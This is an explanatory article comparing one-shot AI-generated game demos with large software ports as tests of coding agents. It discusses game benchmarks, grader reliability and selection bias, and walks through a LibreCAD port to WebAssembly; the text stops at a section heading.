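# Large software ports and one-shot game demos as tests of AI coding agents

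## What the two kinds of test ask of a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it stops or someone stops it. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Well-known harnesses include Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. In *MiMo Code*, Xiaomi's description of an agent it built on top of OpenCode, the model reasons and makes decisions, while the harness manages the tools, saves the state of the work and assembles what the model reads in each round.

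An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) make this point in *LongCLI-Bench*, a set of 20 long command-line programming tasks. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also count the prompt, the tools and the memory as part of the system under test, so changing any of these parts means testing a different agent.

People often want to judge a new model before formal benchmark results are available, and two informal tests have become common. One is to ask the model for a small browser game. *One-shot games*, an Artificial Analysis page that compares models on such requests, includes the one-sentence prompt "Create Minesweeper but replace mines with watermelons." The model receives only this prompt and some standing instructions about web rendering, and it has to produce a page that a person can open and play.

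A one-shot demo is a program produced from a single prompt, with no follow-up from a person, but the public uses the label more loosely. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) describes a "one-shot" trend that includes playable imitations of "Call of Duty" and "Counter-Strike", which gamers were posting on X in August 2026 under titles like "Claude of Duty". It also reports that many of these games were made with a prompting workflow called the Gauntlet Loop, and that making anything that looks original can take many turns with a model. Someone judging a published demo therefore has to find out whether it came from a single prompt.

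The other test starts from a program that already exists. In June 2026 a developer who publishes as Magik wanted to sketch floor plans without installing anything, and prompted the model GLM-5.2, running in OpenCode, to make the desktop drawing program LibreCAD run in a browser. It worked "with some guidance", according to *LibreCAD in your browser* (2026). Like the game, the result is an interactive program in a browser tab, but the agent started from a mature C++ codebase rather than an empty file.

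### What counts as a port

A port makes an existing program run on another platform or technology while keeping its behaviour. The work this requires of an agent differs greatly from one port to another.

Moving LibreCAD to the browser is a platform port, meaning that the host changes but most of the source code stays the same. The agent receives the complete source and must build a version that runs on the new host. LibreCAD is written in C++ and uses Qt, a toolkit for desktop interfaces. Compilers can turn this code into WebAssembly, a compact binary format that browsers run, and Qt officially supports doing so. OSArch (2026), a site about open-source software for architecture, found the port interesting partly because so little of the application itself had to change.

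The work in a platform port tends to be in the parts of the program that depended on its old host. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 migrations of real open-source projects, includes a move from POSIX, the common interface of Unix-like systems, to a form of WebAssembly that runs outside the browser. In that move, the program loses process control, memory mapping and its usual access to files, and can use only what the new host explicitly grants.

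A rewrite replaces the source code itself. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the agent must move cmark, a Markdown parser, from C to Rust. It gets the working C repository, build tools for both languages, a written instruction and no network access. It must return a repository that behaves identically and has no C in the source or in anything the build pulls in, so a thin Rust wrapper around the old parser does not count. The agent has to redesign how the program manages ownership of its data, which Rust, unlike C, makes explicit. An untouched copy of the original would pass every test of behaviour, so Hong and colleagues check separately that the old code is gone.

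In a reimplementation, the agent must reproduce a program without seeing its source code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only the executable and documentation for a program such as SQLite or FFmpeg. The agent can run the executable to see what it does but cannot read or decompile it. It must write source code, in any language, and a build script for a program that behaves the same way.

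Building a one-shot game loosely resembles reimplementation. Minesweeper already exists, and the model has to build something like it without the source code. But the model isn't given the original for comparison and doesn't have to match it, and a variation such as Minesweeper with watermelons could hardly do so.

### Three things that "long" can mean

A long-horizon task requires many dependent steps over hours or days, so early mistakes affect later work. Benchmark designers use the phrase more loosely. Peng and colleagues list five quantities it can refer to, including the minimum number of actions needed, the depth of the dependency chain and the duration of the run. A comparison of a game with a port only needs to distinguish the size of the finished program, the length of the agent's run and the number of decisions that depend on earlier ones.

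Program size is the easiest feature to report and probably the least informative. The browser port of LibreCAD is large because LibreCAD was already large. SWE Refactor Bench allows 6 to 10 hours for its three platform tasks, which start from 16,000 to 358,000 lines of code, but 12 to 30 hours for its seven language rewrites, which start from at most about 40,000 lines. The designers chose these limits, which don't measure difficulty, but they suit the work because most lines in a platform port can stay as they are.

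Feng and colleagues report figures with a similar mismatch between the amount of code and the time an expert would need. Their tasks average more than 15,000 lines of code, about 66 times the 228 in Terminal-Bench 2, another set of command-line tasks. An expert would need only about five times as long, at over 1,000 minutes against 207.

Run length depends on the agent as much as on the task, so a long run doesn't by itself show that a task is long-horizon. Rašić's *Vibecode Benchmarks*, a running collection of games made from fixed prompts, lists a single-file strategy game that GPT-6.1 Terra finished in four and a half minutes in Codex. Qwen3.8-27B, in a different harness, took five hours on the same prompt and used 10 million input tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). That is more than a third of the 27.2 million tokens that *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues,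 2026) reports for an average attempt at one of its 20 very long software tasks.

One remedy is to measure a task by how long it takes people, so that a slow agent doesn't make it look long. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes a growing practice of rating agents by the duration of the tasks they complete reliably, measured by human performance. Agents and people can take vastly different amounts of time on the same task. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of reimplementation tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 almost perfectly rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Another MirrorCode run went on for 19 days without human intervention.

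Two tasks can take a person equally long and still differ greatly in how much each step depends on earlier ones, which human time doesn't measure. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renames with a change that runs from a database schema through storage and an API to the client program. A mistake in the schema can break everything built on it, and the agent may not notice until the client fails, whereas a mistake in one rename leaves the others unaffected. The number of turns doesn't measure this difference either, because one shell command can alter hundreds of files while a single obscure fault can take an afternoon to resolve.

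Long chains of steps are hard even for a good agent. If an agent succeeds at each step with the same probability *p*, the steps are independent and it cannot recover from a failure, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 80% per repair, the chance of completing four repairs is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 99% per step, the chance of completing every step falls below one half at the 69th step. Real agents recover from some errors, so Peng and colleagues treat the formula only as a baseline.

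It is a useful baseline because the chances of failure compound this way even when the repairs are unrelated. An agent that completes all four repairs 41% of the time has shown no special weakness over long stretches, since it has simply had four chances to fail. If it completes them only 10% of the time, something else has gone wrong, and the agent's own earlier work may be one cause. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software issues in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct repository, and 36.5% when they had to continue from the repository as they had left it. In the baseline setting, nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could solve from the correct state.

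### The claim, and five ways to check it

The case for ports is that a hard port measures long-horizon coding ability better than a short generated demo does. Long-horizon ability here means keeping work sound to the end when later steps depend on earlier ones. "Better" is too vague to test until it is broken into properties that someone can check for a particular port or demo.

A useful test separates strong agents from weak ones. On the 115 tasks in *RoadmapBench* (2026), which come from real version upgrades, the best of thirteen models resolved 39.1% and the weakest 5.2%. The strictest measure in Yang and colleagues' May 2026 results, which requires a program to pass every test, did not separate the nine models because they all scored zero.

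Other people should be able to repeat the test with the same task, instruction, harness and budget, and get roughly the same result. Agents' results vary from run to run, so a single success may be luck. Feng and colleagues average three independent runs for a similar reason.

The grader needs an oracle, a reference for correct behaviour such as the original program. Without one, the grade depends heavily on first impressions. A researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, played an agent's text version of the card game Slay the Spire for about two hours and judged it mostly playable, but found further problems on a closer look months later. Willison (2026), a software developer, thinks being able to compare output with a trusted implementation makes building software with agents "much more of a safe bet".

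The result should also be due to the agent. A person may have steered the agent, or much of the finished program may be inherited code, which the agent neither wrote nor changed. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes using AI to produce about 25,000 lines of Rust for a browser's JavaScript engine in two weeks. Kling decided what to port and in what order, and gave hundreds of small prompts, so the result is partly due to Kling.

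The result should also not be explained by memorisation, where the model reproduces code from its training data instead of working it out. Yang and colleagues made agents write in a different language from the original, but the outcome was hard to interpret because two Claude Opus models did markedly worse while all three GPT models improved. Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, but Epoch AI still cannot rule out that memorisation helped.

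## Running a one-shot game test and reading the result

Rašić's collection is a useful template for a one-shot game test because every AI model gets the same prompt for each game. Rašić's rule is to send no follow-ups. The five games are Minesweeper, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a real-time strategy game, a flight simulator with biplane dogfights, and a Minecraft-style game set in a world of blocks (voxels).

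The prompts range from one sentence to six. The longest calls for a strategy game like the old WarCraft or Command & Conquer, in which the player can put up buildings, create units, gather resources and uncover the map. It lets the model leave out computer opponents, multiplayer and sound. All five prompts require the game to be a single file, which makes it easy to open and publish.

Rašić gives the two puzzles to a model in a chat window and the other three games to a coding agent, then publishes each playable game and its source code, usually with the harness, the effort setting (how much reasoning the model does) and, for recent entries, the cost and running time. There are no scores, so visitors play the games and judge for themselves.

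At least two games were fixed after the first attempt, despite the rule against follow-ups. According to notes on the games, Sonnet 5's strategy game had one bug reported and fixed, and Minesweeper by Gemma 4-12B, a small model, had syntax errors that needed manual repair. Such notes are worth looking for. A syntax error can stop a browser from running a script at all, so a strict grader might have failed that Minesweeper as delivered.

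The prompts are fixed, but the harnesses and effort settings differ, which also makes the models harder to compare. Recent GPT models ran in Codex, most of the recent Claude models in Claude Code, and Qwen 4 Max in a harness called Pi, at effort settings from medium to maximum. The amount of work behind two games from the same prompt can therefore be very different. The strategy game cost $0.17 with GPT-6.1 Terra and $21 with Opus 5.

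The tasks have become harder as models have improved. Every entry from 2025 is a Minesweeper game. In 2026 only two small models still got that prompt, while the leading ones moved on to the strategy game and later to the voxel game and the flight simulator. By November, Rašić considered even these easy for the newest models, which now differ "mainly in the interpretation and effort put in" (*AI is building me a web browser*, 2026). Rašić has since set an agent to write a whole web browser.

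Two experiments by Willison show how differently two models can interpret the same prompt. In August, Willison (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 two old images about a gang of thieving raccoons and told it to make a 3D browser game independently, without asking for further design decisions. Two days later, Willison (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same prompt. Fable 5 made a game about a single raccoon that runs around a back yard collecting coins and fish. In GPT-5.6 Sol's game, the raccoon is in a museum and has to rescue two crewmates, who then stack on top of each other to break a golden sardine out of its case.

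Willison thought the museum game was much better and closer to the idea of a heist. But the prompt allowed both games, so his preference partly reflects his taste in game design. Once every leading model can do what the prompt requires, a grader is mostly comparing how each one handles the details the prompt leaves open. That comparison can help someone pick a model for prototypes, but it provides little evidence about which agent would keep a large codebase sound for a week.

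### The case for games

There is still a serious argument for judging coding models by their games, and it starts with the faults of the alternatives. A polished personal website relies mostly on libraries. In much commercial programming, the hard part is knowing what to build, and building it is fairly routine. Programming contests reuse a limited set of patterns.

On this argument, a game impresses people only if it offers something new, so the model has to invent mechanics that fit a loose request. It also has to foresee how people will play, including odd situations that arise only after hundreds of passes through the game's main loop. Finally, it needs a sense of what players enjoy, which matters in most other software too.

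Many popular game prompts require little invention. Minesweeper, Sokoban and Minecraft already have rules, and the name "Minecraft" alone specifies much of the design. In *Vibe Coded Games Experiments*, Sweigart (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 generate a batch of generic games, and the successes included Asteroids, Snake, Tetris and 2048. Models have had many chances to encounter such games in training, and a working copy doesn't demonstrate invention.

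Models do invent when the prompt leaves room. In the back-yard raccoon game, Fable 5 added a guard dog that nobody had requested and that changes how the game plays. The dog appears from the third night, follows the player by scent even without line of sight, and gives up once the player is far enough away. The agent also wrote an automated test of the dog's behaviour. An open-ended prompt like this one tests invention much better than a request for a clone.

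Games also depend on libraries more than the argument implies. Rašić lets models use outside libraries in three of the five prompts. In *Battle Drones*, an account of a strategy game built with coding agents, Willison (2026) reports finding out only after several versions that Claude had been using Phaser, a framework for two-dimensional games. A framework handles much of the programming that would otherwise make a game difficult, though it doesn't set rules such as what the units cost or who wins.

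The premise about foreseeing odd situations is sound, but a demo tests it only if somebody plays long enough. A short video on social media can show that a game starts and looks good, but not whether it still works after an hour or whether the player can lose, restart and play again. Even METR's two-hour session with a card game missed some problems, and most people who judge a demo play far less than that.

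Agents also miss obvious faults. In the first version of GPT-5.6 Sol's museum game, each raccoon had a giant black eyeball floating over its head. The agent had reviewed screenshots during its 52 minutes of work without noticing. It fixed the eyeballs after Willison asked why they were there and told it to fix them, but a strict no-follow-up rule would have left them in the game.

### Whether the games are any fun

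Until recently, models did worst at making the game enjoyable. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls that Fable 5's raccoon game looked like a game but played very poorly, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's became dull after about 90 seconds. As late as September, Willison told an audience that designing a fun game was still a job for people.

A month later the assessment had changed. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes four browser games that were a real pleasure to play, all built without looking at the code. Willison credits Claude Opus 5.5 in particular with better 3D modelling, music and game design, and now finds it "shockingly easy" to build games that play well. GPT-6 Astra could also build a game but wasn't quite as good at making it fun. Willison calls this an impression, not an exhaustive study.

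One of the four, Tree Appreciator, is a true one-shot demo. Willison asked Opus 5.5 for a game about the differences between two computer-generated trees and told it to think hard about making the game fun and beautiful. From that one prompt, the model built a spot-the-difference game with music, animation and achievements in three hours and seven minutes. Willison supplied the idea, but the model had to turn it into a game worth playing.

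*Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) reports a similar change. A fighting game that Toumbourou built in June, mostly with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. In November, Fable 5.2 worked from the nephew's drawings and produced a version that was "a lot of fun". The drawings already included five heroes with special powers, twelve bosses and the outline of a story, so the nephew had done a fair amount of the inventing.

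Willison kept working on his strategy game, Battle Drones, through 12 major versions and 321 commits (saved sets of changes), nearly all without code review. The first version, which Fable 5 built in July, was barely a proof of concept. The second had better graphics and a mode in which the computer played itself. For the third, in October, Willison switched to Opus 5.5 and asked for a massive improvement in graphics and gameplay, with new units and better balance. The result looked like a real game but still got boring quickly.

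Willison then told Opus 5.5 to make the game "a LOT more fun". The agent spent 12 hours playtesting new features and rebalancing the game, and the result was very entertaining. The model was the same as for the third version, but this time a person had played the game, found it dull and made enjoyment the explicit goal. Later versions added 3D models, random maps and multiplayer.

Small amounts of direction can help too. In *Seven Tricks for Making Better Action Games with Claude Opus 5.5*, abagames (2026) considers the model capable at nearly every part of game development, but finds that a few small additions to the usual process noticeably improve how a game feels. A one-shot rule keeps such help out of the result, but it also leaves out what an agent can do with feedback, so only the first version of Battle Drones would have counted.

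All of this evidence about fun comes from people reporting what they enjoyed, and their standards change. In August, Willison thought Fable 5 had done "a pretty good job" of the raccoon game, but by November, after playing better ones, remembered it as poor. Both judgements may be fair, since building a whole game from two images was impressive at the time. But a grader who wants to compare an August model with a November model needs to judge both by the same standard.

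A game prompt is a better test than a port of how an agent handles a vague request, because the agent has to decide what the program should be. A port gives almost no information about this. LibreCAD's developers settled long ago what each drawing command does, so an agent that moves the program to a browser doesn't have to judge what users would enjoy.

That same freedom makes long-horizon ability harder to measure. Because a game can be dull but work reliably, or charming but break on its third level, a grader who gives a single overall verdict can't tell whether the agent lacks taste or can't keep a program working.

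### Published demos and the best of many runs

When a laboratory publishes its own demos, readers also rarely know how many attempts came before the one shown. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with a gallery of programs and the short prompts that produced them. One was a two-dimensional space game, EV: Pocket Skirmish, in which the player flew a ship, shot asteroids and fought computer-controlled ships. It was polished, and even the sound was good.

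A user who gives every new model a similar prompt then tried to reproduce it. Several dozen attempts with OpenAI's own prompt, across several models and settings, produced nothing comparable. GPT-5.1 reliably produced a version of Asteroids, often with one or two glaring faults, poor sound and a couple of enemy ships that could barely fight. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, it replaced the gallery with new outputs from the same prompts. The new space game was much simpler than the old one and close to what the user had been getting.

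This doesn't prove that OpenAI picked the original from many attempts, because different settings or a different version of the model could also explain the result. The attempts were also spread over several models, so fewer of them tested GPT-5.1. Even 36 straight failures under identical conditions would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 8%, because 0.92³⁶ is roughly 5%.

The same arithmetic shows why selection is so effective. If a share *p* of a model's outputs are as good as the published one, the chance of getting at least one in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a success rate of 8%, a publisher who runs the prompt 36 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one game that good, while a reader who runs it once has an 8% chance.

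Selection can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a weak model succeeds 2% of the time and a strong one 50% of the time. If the weak model's maker runs it 100 times and shows the best result, the maker has an 87% chance of getting at least one success to show. An independent tester who runs the strong model once has a 50% chance. The weak model will often look better, although the strong one is 25 times as likely to succeed for an ordinary user.

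Successes can be overreported even when no single publisher selects them. If a thousand people try a prompt and only the delighted ones write about it, readers see only successes and can't estimate how many attempts failed. Toumbourou reported one success, whereas Sweigart described the whole range, in which some games worked decently, some were rough and others failed altogether. Sweigart's account is less exciting but more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

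Rašić's fixed prompts make it harder to favour a model by choosing a prompt that suits it, but they don't prevent someone from picking which run to show. The collection shows one game for each model and prompt and doesn't give the number of attempts. Anyone publishing a similar test can easily solve this by setting the number of runs in advance and putting them all online.

### Games with a specification and a proper play-through

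Two benchmarks from 2026 also test agents by having them build games, but don't rely on a casual judgment of the result. *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 111 browser games in seven families, such as puzzles, shooters and management games. For each game, the agent gets a fixed specification that covers the aim, controls, objects, rules, visible feedback and acceptance conditions. It has one attempt to build the game in a standard workspace.

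A second agent, running on GPT-5.4, then evaluates the game by playing it in a real Chrome browser for up to two hours. It plans its checks from the same specification and must base its judgement on what happens on the screen. It can use the source code to help explain a failure, but not to give credit. A game is "excellent" if it meets the main requirements completely and stably, "usable" if a player can get through the main path despite lesser defects, and "unusable" if a player can't complete the central loop or reach the game.

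*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks in Godot, an open-source game engine. The engine handles drawing, physics and input, but the agent has to connect its own scenes, scripts and images into a game the engine can launch. The agent sees an open-ended description of the experience the player should have, but not the scoring list, which has up to 24 observable requirements.

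The agent must submit the game along with recordings of timed key presses and mouse movements that demonstrate it. The grading program launches the game, replays these inputs and samples two frames a second from the resulting video. A model that can read images then scores the frames against the hidden list. If the game won't launch, or no recording is readable, the score is zero.

The final score weights core mechanics and screen readability at 15% each, and depth of content and artistic presentation at 35% each. These weights make little difference to the best score, which would rise from about 41% to about 44% if all four categories counted equally.

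Five models appear in both sets of results. The first two columns of figures give the share of browser games that reached each standard, and games rated excellent also count as "usable". The last column gives the average score on the Godot tasks.

| Model | Usable browser games | Excellent browser games | Godot score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9% | 20.2% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 16.4% | 39.5% |
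| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.0% | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.8% | 12.0% | 18.3% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's browser figures are from its thinking mode. Without thinking, its usable rate fell to 44.1%. Kimi K2.5, the weakest of the 14 configurations on the browser games, reached 38.3%. On the Godot tasks, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 24.1% and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 11.0%.

Full credit requires the quality of a small publishable game, and a feature that exists only as a label or decoration earns at most half marks, so a Godot score of 41% doesn't mean that 41% of the games worked. Most of the stronger agents submitted projects that launched and recordings that replayed, but lost their points when the judge assessed the gameplay.

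Both sets of scores come from the spring models, so they don't directly measure Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. A September survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), includes Signal Rail Dispatcher, a newer GameCraft-Bench game made by a system called Seele02-pro. The survey presents such gallery pieces as illustrations, separate from the comparison over the full set of tasks. Given the progress Willison describes, current agents would probably score higher than those in the table.

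### How the games fail

The failures in *WebGameBench* often would not show in a screenshot. Kimi K2.5's version of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into bricks, loaded normally, but an error in the Phaser physics code broke the controls after the game started. In its Tetris, the mobile layout and touch controls prevented stable play. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working versions of both games.

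Agents' success depends heavily on how complex the game is. Before testing, the benchmark's designers sorted the specifications into four levels by the number of pages and modules and the complexity of the game logic. Across all configurations, agents delivered usable games in 74% of attempts at the lowest level and 76% at the next. The rate fell to 52% at the third level and 13% at the highest, where 12 of 95 valid attempts succeeded.

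The third level separates models best. Opus 4.7 produced 49 usable games out of 65, and Kimi K2.5 produced 22 out of 68. At the lowest level, several models were close to the maximum, with 11 usable games out of 12. At the highest level, which had only seven tasks, nearly every model failed. This pattern fits Rašić's verdict that small games are now easy. A test stops separating models when it is too easy for all of them, but a more demanding game can separate them again.

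The Godot agents were better at writing rules than at making whole games. Opus 4.7 earned 55% of the available credit for core mechanics but 39% for depth of content and 37% for presentation. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents can often build a recognisable piece of play but struggle to extend it into a complete, coherent game. This result bears more directly on whether agents can do long work than anything in a quick demo does, because later levels, progression and feedback all have to fit the rules the agent wrote first.

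Some scores are low simply because the agent didn't meet the requirement to submit recordings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often ignored or broke this requirement, and it scored 2% despite a 62% usable rate on the browser games. All five of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's zero scores were also for games that launched but came without recordings. Forgetting a required part of the delivery is a failure in an agent meant to work alone, but it is very weak evidence about whether the agent can write a game. A tester should report missing recordings separately from game quality.

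More tool calls didn't help MiMo-V2.5-Pro either. It made a median of 128 per task, and the number of calls had almost no correlation with the score (*r* = 0.016). The model tended to write a full set of files before checking any of them, then mostly ran shell commands.

Luo and colleagues also argue that agents do better when they look at the running game. In one strategy game, Kimi K2.6 inspected the screen repeatedly and fixed the misplaced units and missing highlights it found. The example is convincing, but the totals don't show a clear benefit across models. Kimi K2.6 looked at the screen about 21 times per task, Opus 4.7 about 14 times and GPT-5.5 only twice, yet GPT-5.5 finished nearly level with Opus 4.7 and well ahead of Kimi K2.6. An agent can also look at a fault and fail to recognize it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its floating eyeballs.

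### How far to trust the graders

When a model replaces a person as judge, its verdicts need to be checked against human ones. For WebGameBench, five people tested a sample of 43 games, with two independent tests for each. The automatic evaluator agreed with them on whether a game was at least usable 85% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, but only 67% of the time at the medium setting. The evaluator's settings therefore need to be chosen as carefully as those of the agent under test.

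Agreement on all three labels was just 50%, mainly because the evaluator rated 12 games as usable that people had rated excellent. The excellent rates in the table may therefore be too low. The usable rates are safer for comparing models, but an error rate of 15% still makes small differences doubtful, such as those between GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, which are within three percentage points of one another.

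The GameCraft-Bench judge gives consistent scores, which varied by about half a percentage point or less when Luo and colleagues had it score the same recordings ten times. But consistent scores can still be inaccurate. On Kimi K2.6's games from three families, the judge gave an average of 26.0% and people gave 22.7%. For idle games, where progress continues with little player input, the judge scored almost nine points higher than people did. The two-point gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is too small to show which builds better games.

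The two benchmarks also differ in who decides what the grader sees. In GameCraft-Bench the agent supplies the demonstration, so it can avoid a broken part of its game. The hidden scoring list limits this, because the agent gets no credit for a required feature it doesn't show. The WebGameBench evaluator explores the game itself and can find faults the agent would not have shown, but its findings depend on how well it explores. Luo and colleagues chose recordings to avoid that dependence.

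*GameLogicBench* (2026) uses a stricter check, testing the game's internal state at individual ticks, the small steps in which a game updates. This can establish that a collision removed exactly one life at the right moment, which a judge looking at two frames a second could easily miss. Someone has to decide in advance what the state should be, so the method is far better suited to checking rules and scoring than to judging how charming a game is.

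These methods measure whether the agent built what the specification described. None of them measures enjoyment, and Luo and colleagues explicitly exclude it. For a test of coding ability, this is mostly an advantage, because the result doesn't depend on whether the grader likes the game's subject.

Much of the one-shot demo's weakness therefore comes from loose grading, which a tester can improve without a research budget. Rašić's strategy prompt already requires that the player be able to construct buildings, create units, gather resources and uncover the whole map. A tester can list these requirements before the run, add starting, finishing and restarting if the game has an ending, and play until each one has worked or failed. If two people do this separately, they can also see how far their results agree. A prompt with more demanding rules would keep the strongest agents from all getting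 full marks.

The harder problem is that a written specification always leaves something open. If the prompt doesn't say how fast a unit should move or what happens when two units try to enter the same square, the grader has to accept any reasonable answer or invent a requirement the agent never saw. WebGameBench's specifications are far more detailed than Rašić's six sentences, but its evaluator and the human players still labeled half of the games differently.

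## A worked port: LibreCAD in the browser

*LibreCAD in your browser* describes Magik's port of LibreCAD in enough detail to follow it problem by problem. Magik wrote the short introduction, which covers the tools, the help and the state of the result. A language model, presumably GLM-5.2, wrote the technical account that follows. Magik considers that account roughly accurate, and expects the program to contain "horrible bugs upon closer inspection".

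Unlike a log, a model's account of its own work may leave out failed attempts or hints from a person. But most of the technical explanations in this account agree with what the developers of Qt, the compiler and Chrome's JavaScript engine have published. Magik also wasn't trying to test a model and had never heard of LibreCAD before looking for a program to port.

### The first build

Qt describes building for WebAssembly as similar to building for its other platforms. A developer first installs Emscripten, which compiles C++ to WebAssembly. The developer then installs Qt or builds it from source, and builds the application. GLM-5.2 did this in a Docker image, a packaged Linux environment that other people can recreate.

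Early in the port, CMake, the program that prepares the build, couldn't find Qt when it used Emscripten's configuration file, which specifies the compiler and libraries to use. The agent had to use Qt's own version of the file instead.

The agent also had to work out which parts of LibreCAD's startup make no sense on a web page, such as reading command-line arguments, showing a splash screen and first-run dialog, and checking online for a new version. It put these parts behind compile-time conditions, so the browser version omits them and the desktop version builds as before. The main window then appeared with its toolbars, and the drawing area responded to the mouse and keyboard.

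This stage required reading build errors, finding the right settings and carefully editing unfamiliar code. These skills are useful, but the feedback is quick. A wrong configuration file stops the build at once, and correcting it rarely breaks anything else. The model described the first 90% of the work as "mechanical" in this way, though that figure is only an impression. A screenshot taken at this point would already have looked like a finished port.

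### Why a desktop dialog can't wait in a browser

Dialogs caused the first serious problem. Like many desktop programs, LibreCAD opens them with a Qt function called `QDialog::exec()`, which shows the dialog and doesn't return until the user closes it, so the next line of code can use the answer. The program stays responsive while the dialog is open because `exec()` runs an event loop, which waits for the next click or key press and handles it. A drop-down list inside the dialog runs another loop, and a colour picker opened from the preferences adds one more.

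A browser runs its own event loop, and a page can't take it over. Qt's *Wasm Event Dispatcher Asyncify Redesign* explains that the browser passes an event to the program, which must handle it and return control. If this takes too long, the browser marks the tab as unresponsive. The browser also has no function that a program can call to wait for the next event.

Returning control normally means leaving every function in progress. The computer tracks those functions and their local data on a stack, so once the program has left them all, `exec()` has no caller to return to.

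Qt's developers had known about this for years. In the Qt 5 documentation, they told programmers never to call `QDialog::exec()` in WebAssembly programs. The alternative is `open()`, which shows the dialog and returns immediately, so any code that should run after the user answers has to move into a separate function. Zucchetti complains in *QDialog::exec() using Coroutines instead of QEventLoop* that this often means splitting existing code across several functions and testing it extensively.

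Sørvig (2024), in *Qt for WebAssembly status update*, told other Qt developers that moving away from `exec()` might be the best option for the moment, which was reasonable advice at the time. LibreCAD has so many dialogs that following it would have been a large job, though much of the work would have been similar edits that hardly depended on one another.

### Asyncify can suspend only one call

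Emscripten's Asyncify feature makes it possible to keep the original code by rewriting the compiled program so that functions can pause partway through and resume later. A source comment in Chromium describes the method as unwinding the stack at the blocking call and rewinding it when the awaited operation has finished. To unwind, the program saves the state of the functions in progress and exits them, which returns control to the browser. When the user closes the dialog, the program re-enters those functions, restores their state and continues from where it stopped.

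Asyncify makes the program bigger and slower, typically by about 50%, according to Emscripten's *Asynchronous Code*. Sørvig also found that it didn't scale well to software the size of Qt. But Asyncify works in all the major browsers, and a single dialog opens and closes correctly.

Asyncify fails when one dialog opens another. According to Emscripten's documentation, it isn't safe to start a second asynchronous operation before the first has finished. When a LibreCAD user opens the preferences, the program suspends until the dialog closes. If the user then clicks a drop-down list in that dialog, the program has to suspend a second time, and it freezes. LibreCAD's preferences have many drop-down lists and colour buttons, so this made the port unusable as a drawing program.

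Finding the cause took care because a frozen page can have several explanations. The Qt bug report *WASM* describes a simple test program that froze at its first `exec()` call under Qt 6.5.0, although the installed package was supposed to include Asyncify. LibreCAD's freeze could therefore have come from a missing setting or a fault in Qt. The important clue was that a dialog opened normally and the program froze only when something inside the dialog opened.

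Somebody had to click through the program to see these faults. GLM-5.2 can't process images, and Magik thinks vision and the ability to operate a computer would have helped it enormously to debug on its own. Magik probably noticed and reported at least some of them, but the page doesn't list what the model was told.

Human developers get stuck at the same place. On Qt's forum, ldraconus described porting a program that nested dialogs only two deep, in two places. Several attempts had failed, and the best remaining idea was to close the outer dialog, show the inner one, and then show the outer one again. That might be tolerable for two dialogs, but it would be a poor way to fix LibreCAD's preferences.

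### Changing the foundation

The port solved the problem with JavaScript Promise Integration (JSPI), in which the browser does the suspending. A promise is a JavaScript object that stands for a result that isn't ready yet. When a WebAssembly program calls a JavaScript function that returns a promise, the browser can suspend the program's current computation and resume it once the result arrives, as *Introducing the WebAssembly JavaScript Promise Integration API*, from the project behind Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine, explains.

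With JSPI, each suspended computation keeps its own stack. A new click can start another computation while the first is waiting, and the browser can suspend that one too. The preferences dialog, a colour picker and a drop-down list can therefore all wait at the same time. In V8's small demonstration, each suspended call added roughly a microsecond, which doesn't matter when the program is waiting for a person.

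LibreCAD's dialogs could stay as they were, but Qt had to change because of exceptions, which C++ code uses to report an error to whichever function can handle it. Emscripten can emulate exceptions with JavaScript or use WebAssembly's built-in support. According to Qt's task list for JSPI builds, Asyncify is paired with the emulation and JSPI with the built-in support, and every module that uses exceptions must use the right type of exception support.

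According to the model's account, the ready-made Qt packages had neither JSPI nor built-in exceptions enabled, so the port needed Qt 6.9.3 compiled from source with both. That meant replacing the underlying framework of a program that already started, drew its window and accepted input.

This decision required more judgement than anything in the first build. An agent that looked only at the visible fault could have spent days replacing drop-down lists one at a time. The agent also had to recognise that the advice in Sørvig's 2024 update was out of date. Chrome then supported JSPI only behind an experimental flag, but Chrome 137 had since made it generally available.

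Because it relied on JSPI, the port worked in June only in recent Chromium-based browsers such as Chrome and Edge. Other browsers were already adding support. WebKit's *News from WWDC26* (2026) lists JSPI among the features of the Safari 27 beta, and MDN's *Firefox 153 release notes for developers (Stable)* list it as enabled. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) date that version to July 21, about three weeks after Magik published the port.

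### Three changes that had to work together

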